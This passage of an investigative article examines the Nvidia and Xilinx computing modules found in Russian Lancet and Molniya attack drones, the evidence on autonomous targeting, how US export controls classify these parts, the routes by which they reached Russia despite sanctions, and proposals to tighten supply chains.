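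None of these descriptions of IRRA or Arsenal mentions a Jetson. The DIU's March 2026 release mentions one but does not name IRRA, and it says the Russians were still trying to achieve autonomous targeting in the Lancet. The module displayed in 2023 and the software in ZALA's publicity may therefore belong to different generations of the drone.

Even if ZALA's version is correct, the Lancet can hit something no one chose if the lock slips after the link fails, as may have happened in the CV-90 attack. That would be a tracking error rather than autonomous target selection, but an investigator with only the crater and a damaged circuit board could struggle to tell which had happened.

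### What investigators read in the Molniya

Investigators have had much better evidence about the Molniya, another Russian attack drone. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a group of about six drones that were not transmitting radio signals. They carried cameras and Jetson Orin computers, a newer model than the TX2, but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.

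Ukrainian specialists could read the Jetson's contents because the Russians had not encrypted them. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object the system was trained to recognise and attack. From this they worked out that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software would choose the exact object to strike, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

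Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) contrasts this with "last-mile" guidance, in which software steers towards a target an operator has already picked. In the Molniya attack, a person chose the petrol station but did not confirm the final target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

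The case has weaknesses because it relies on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and because the published accounts describe the code without reproducing it. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other Molniyas and photographed the Nvidia module in each, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Still, the missing antennas support the reading of the code, since nobody could have contacted the drone after launch to confirm its final target.

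No one appears to have published comparable software evidence, such as a target list, code or flight log, from a captured Lancet. The argument from missing antennas doesn't apply to the Lancet either, because those in the teardowns carried one radio for commands and another for video. The radios show that an operator could take part, but not that one approved every strike. Examiners could settle much of the dispute if they had an intact Lancet with readable memory, by checking whether its software waits for the operator's confirmation, as ZALA says, and whether a crew can turn that step off.

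## How did the parts reach Russia, and could export controls have stopped them?

ZALA had to obtain a computer to run the Lancet's software. Neither the Jetson TX2 nor the Zynq is a military product, and until 2022 US law placed few restrictions on selling them to civilian buyers, even in Russia.

### How US law classifies the TX2 and the Zynq

The US Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods that may have military uses. It gives the more sensitive ones a number on its Commerce Control List. It labels other goods under the same regulations EAR99, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

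Arrow, a distributor, lists the TX2 (part 900-83310-0001-000) on its product page under export control number 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption, including many ordinary phones and laptops. The TX2 therefore has this classification because it can encrypt data, regardless of its ability to analyse video.

No teardown has given the full part number of the Lancet's Zynq. LCSC's sales pages for two versions of a common model, *AMD/XILINX XC7Z020-2CLG400I* and *XC7Z020-1CLG400C*, both show 3A991.d, an export-control category for moderately capable programmable chips. Before 2022, exporters could send products in this category to most civilian buyers in Russia without a licence.

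According to The Insider's *Poor man's lend-lease*, in 2020 the Commerce Department began to require licences for FPGAs above a fairly low performance threshold if the Russian buyer was military. A seller who knew that a powerful enough Zynq was going to ZALA would have needed a licence. But the rule depended on what the seller knew, and a reseller could name a civilian customer.

The department closed that gap after Russia's full-scale invasion. From 24 February 2022, exporters needed a licence to send electronics in these categories to anyone in Russia, with narrow exceptions.

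Stephen Bryen, a former US deputy under secretary of defense, wrote in Asia Times that the TX2's main chip comes from Taiwan and that BYD assembles the module in Huizhou, China, with Foxconn in Taiwan as a second source. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls also apply to some foreign-made goods if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. A Hong Kong trader who sends a Chinese-assembled TX2 to Russia may therefore break US law even if the module has never been in the United States.

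In November 2024, the department applied a strict version of this rule to one Malaysian and three Turkish companies. According to the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), they had been passing sensitive American goods on to Russia.

### Which Lancet parts are on the priority list?

Customs officers and banks rarely see a chip's export classification, but they do see customs codes. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom therefore agreed a Common High Priority List of the codes that matter most to Russian weapons makers. The February 2024 version has 50 codes in four tiers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024). (The bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.)

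The codes for the TX2 and the Zynq in this table come from distributors. The others are the likeliest matches for each part's description.

| Lancet part | Customs code | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Zynq | 8542.31 or 8542.39 | Tier 1 |
| NXP and STM32 microcontrollers | 8542.31 | Tier 1 |
| Qorvo amplifier | 8542.33 | Tier 1 |
| u-blox navigation receiver | 8526.91 | Tier 2 |
| Camera | 8525.89 | Tier 3.A |
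| Jetson TX2 | 8471.50 or 8473.30 | Tier 3.A or absent |
| AXI motor | 8501 | Absent |

The TX2 has two possible customs codes because Arrow sells versions for different regions. Arrow's page *900-83310-A401-000* puts the version for India under 8471.50, for processing units, which is on the list. The version for most other markets is under 8473.30, for computer parts, which is not. The two have the same processor and memory, but a bank that screened payments by customs code would check only those for the Indian version.

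A part that is not on the list can still be illegal to send to Russia. The list shows exporters where to be most careful, and the accompanying advice is strictest for the top tiers. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the bureau recommended that exporters obtain signed certificates from buyers outside the countries that had joined the controls. The advice covered the codes for chips like the Zynq, but neither code for the TX2.

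### Why the limits on AI chips do not cover a Jetson

The best-known American controls on Nvidia products have a different purpose, which is to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to train AI models with military uses, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They therefore apply to the very fast processors in data centres.

The rule measures a chip by its "total processing performance", roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The TX2 can do 1.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 21. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, scores almost 16,000. One customer needed the TX2's score for export paperwork and asked for it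 on Nvidia's developer forum because the local distributor did not know it (*Looking for the TPP (Total Processing Performance) for Nvidia Jetson TX2*).

Newer Jetsons are much faster but still fall short. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* puts the Orin NX at up to 157 trillion operations a second. If these are 8-bit operations, the Orin NX scores at most 1,256.

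Lowering the threshold enough to cover the TX2 would also cover a huge number of ordinary computers and games consoles. A drone needs only enough computing power to follow a vehicle in a video, and consumer electronics have had that much for years. So although the 2022 controls forbid the sale of a Jetson to Russia, a shop in Hong Kong or Istanbul can usually buy one without a licence. Arrow's page for the TX2 lists Hong Kong, mainland China and Turkey among its shipping destinations, but not Russia.

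### The sanctions on ZALA and its suppliers

The United States did not sanction ZALA directly until 2 November 2023, according to FLYING's *U.S. Sanctions Take Aim at Russia's Lancet Kamikaze Drones for First Time*. By then, Russian forces had been using the Lancet in Ukraine for more than a year, and Ukraine's military had displayed the TX2 over seven months earlier.

The State Department blocked the US assets of ZALA, Aleksandr Zakharov, his wife and three of his children. Its statement, *Taking Additional Sweeping Measures Against Russia* (2023), calls Zakharov the owner of ZALA, although other accounts name Kalashnikov. On the same day, the Commerce Department added ZALA and 12 other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need special licences. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Entity List Additions* (2023) that it would refuse licences for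 everything under its regulations, except possibly food and medicine.

By then the general embargo already covered the TX2 and the Zynq, so the listing mainly extended the ban to ordinary goods that had not needed a licence. It also warned other companies about ZALA's suppliers.

The State Department's statement is the most detailed official account of those suppliers. Zakharov's daughter owned an electronics company that bought components for ZALA, and a son owned another that bought drones and drone parts. Legion Komplekt supplied motors, and Fotopark sold optics and lenses. A Hong Kong company imported aluminium components for the network.

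ID Solution, a Russian company, obtained electronic components from intermediaries in other countries and sold them to the direct suppliers of a company that makes drones under the ZALA brand. Another company, Mvizion, which the Commerce Department lists in Uzbekistan, sent ID Solution several shipments of electronics and software. A Xilinx chip on this route could have changed hands at least four times after leaving its maker. RUSI, a British defence think tank, also looked for weak points in ZALA's procurement networks in a 2024 paper on disrupting Russian arms production.

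The Insider found customs records showing how ID Solution used the Uzbek route. In February 2023, a month before Ukraine displayed the TX2 and the Zynq, the company brought circuit boards from an American manufacturer into Russia through Uzbekistan. Each board held a Xilinx chip worth more than $80,000. In some cases the declared weight was the same on both legs, so the goods had probably gone straight on without repacking.

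These boards are the closest thing to the Lancet's Zynq in published trade records, but they were almost certainly not for Lancets. The Insider notes that drones usually use chips costing hundreds of dollars, and it doubts the earlier belief that ID Solution was mainly a middleman for drone parts. The records show that a company in ZALA's supply network could get Xilinx products a year after the embargo, but not that it got the Zynq used in the Lancet.

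### What the trade records show about Nvidia

Reuters' *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing* (July 2024) has the best evidence on the TX2. It draws partly on customs data from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Between August and December 2023, shippers in Hong Kong sent Russia $17.6 million worth of Nvidia goods, including Jetson TX2 systems. The goods had passed through countries such as China, Turkey, Thailand and Serbia.

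The two shipments that Reuters describes in most detail, worth $1.58 million and $1.21 million, went from Malachor Electronics to a Moscow firm called Lotos. Malachor's address was a secretarial office in central Hong Kong, and Reuters could not reach its director. The article does not specify which Nvidia products Lotos received or how much of the $17.6 million went on TX2s. Even a small share could have supplied many drones, since $1 million buys 2,500 modules at an assumed price of $400 each.

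Nobody appears to have publicly traced any shipment of Jetsons to ZALA. Reuters names no such delivery, and Lotos is not among the suppliers in the State Department's statement. These shipments also came too late to be the source of the TX2 that Ukraine displayed, which was already in a captured Lancet by March 2023. The customs data do show that someone in Russia could still buy TX2s well over a year after the embargo began.

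*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares two sets of figures for the wider trade in Tier 1 chips. International trade data show exports to Russia falling to between a third and a half of their pre-invasion level in 2022 and 2023. Russian customs data show imports rising to almost $300 million in December 2022, then settling at about $200 million a month. Some exporters may have declared a different destination, which would explain part of the gap.

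Controls seem to have had more effect later. A US official told Reuters that shipments of priority goods to Russia through Hong Kong fell 28 percent between January and May 2024, and those through mainland China fell 19 percent. The official credited enforcement and talks with manufacturers but would not share the full data.

Buyers also told The Insider that they had trouble paying sellers in China. Eight of ten Chinese banks turned down one Russian's payment for legal goods because they feared American sanctions, and a seller in China told another buyer to come in person with suitcases of money. But Arcbase Electronics, a Hong Kong exporter, openly acknowledged that it still supplied Xilinx products to Russia. The Hong Kong government told Reuters that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions.

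### The Czech motor

A manufacturer's withdrawal can do little to keep a cheap product like the AXI motor out of Russia. According to Faragasso, the motor's Czech maker said it had stopped selling it to Russia in 2022 and that the one in the Lancet had probably come from a third-party supplier. This is plausible because model-aircraft hobbyists around the world buy these motors, but ZALA could also have bought a supply before 2022. No one has published a production date for the motor, so it is unclear which happened.

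Faragasso thinks the tape over the logo in some photographs was a Russian attempt to disguise the motor's use, though anyone who knew the product could still recognize its shape.

### Could ZALA have been using old stock?

The TX2 went on sale in 2017, and Nvidia says it halted sales to Russia in March 2022. For about five years, ZALA or a civilian front company could have bought modules through ordinary shops. Nothing published about the module displayed in March 2023 rules this out. If ZALA bought that module before the war, the 2022 embargo could not have prevented the purchase.

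Old stock cannot explain all the parts, however. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions envoy, said some components in the Lancets from the March 2026 attack on Kyiv dated from 2023 and 2024, according to Khomenko. Someone must have obtained those parts after the embargo. But the only part whose date and type he has described in detail is the pulse transformer, a simple component that many companies make. A date for the processor would be much more useful, but Vlasiuk has not published one.

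Finds in other Russian weapons are better evidence that Nvidia modules reached Russia after the company left the Russian market. War & Sanctions recorded an Orin Nano kit in a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed-136. That kit did not go on sale until March 2023, after Nvidia had left. The DIU has also reported an Orin in the V2U drone.

The most recent case is the S-71 Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile. *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026), a 12 August statement by the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, reports an Orin module in one and suggests only that the missile may use artificial intelligence. HotHardware identifies the module from its markings as an Orin NX and reports a packaging date of October 2025. The module therefore went from the factory to a Russian missile and then to a Ukrainian laboratory in about ten months at most.

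These weapons show that Russian arms makers can get new Jetsons quickly, but they come from manufacturers other than ZALA, so they do not show that ZALA has bought Orins. If ZALA's newer Lancets contain a Jetson, as the DIU's March 2026 statement indicates, the company would not have needed to stockpile old ones.

### What could be done about it?

Faragasso wants manufacturers to stop using distributors for critical parts and sell them directly, so that one compliance office sees every order and can investigate suspicious buyers. If companies keep using distributors, he wants stricter checks on customers. He also wants to end exports of certain key parts to China, because China does not control their resale to Russia.

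Nvidia says it cannot track a product after its first sale. After the Monochrome find, it said that Orin modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia, and that many resellers sell used ones. It had given Reuters a similar explanation in 2024. Both times it promised to act against any customer who broke export law, as it had in a shorter statement that May (NVIDIA 2024).

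Second-hand sales could easily explain a few TX2s, especially since Arrow now marks the module as obsolete. They are a weaker explanation for a module that reached a missile within ten months of being packaged. Nvidia may be able to learn more than it implied in its answer. If it or its distributors keep records of serial numbers, the markings on a captured module could identify the first buyer, even if later buyers can't be traced.

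Electronics distributors told The Insider that a diversion can be stopped only when a main distributor makes the sale, because the manufacturer has no control afterwards. They thought it impractical to track $10 chips but possible to track $100,000 ones. According to The Insider, two or three inspectors visited a foreign company that bought FPGAs at $4,000 or more each, even when it ordered only a few. A Jetson costs a few hundred dollars, so it would be reasonable to check a new trading company that orders 500, but not to visit every student who buys one.

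A ban on exports to China would be harder to apply to a module that BYD assembles there. Nvidia would have to move production or stop selling to the country's many civilian robotics companies. Bryen, who blames offshore manufacturing and weak American action, argues that the United States needs close cooperation with the countries where the factories are. He is right that the location makes enforcement harder, because American investigators cannot simply search an office in Hong Kong. But US law can still apply to the modules through the foreign direct product rule.

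Bryen also writes that neither Nvidia nor u-blox broke any law by selling these products. No published evidence contradicts him. AMD, which now owns Xilinx, told The Insider that it suspended all sales to Russia immediately after the invasion, but did not explain how the chips were still getting there. A company can be found negligent even if it broke no export rule. In December 2025, Ukrainian plaintiffs sued AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas, accusing them of negligence over chips in Russian and Iranian weapons.

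Governments have mostly pursued the middlemen. In December 2023, the United States blacklisted the Belgian businessman Hans De Geetere and five companies for diverting American electronics to Russia and China, according to the Federal Register (2023). In April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) added 60 entities to its list of those that support Russia's military. Such lists make business harder for the companies on them, but setting up a new company in Russia costs about $300, according to The Insider.

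Tighter rules on the products would not solve this problem either. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that had reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Those chips are far more expensive than a Jetson and much more strictly controlled. Export controls could probably never have kept ZALA from getting a few TX2s. They have a better chance of making a steady supply of thousands slower and more expensive, particularly if distributors look closely at large orders from new customers.
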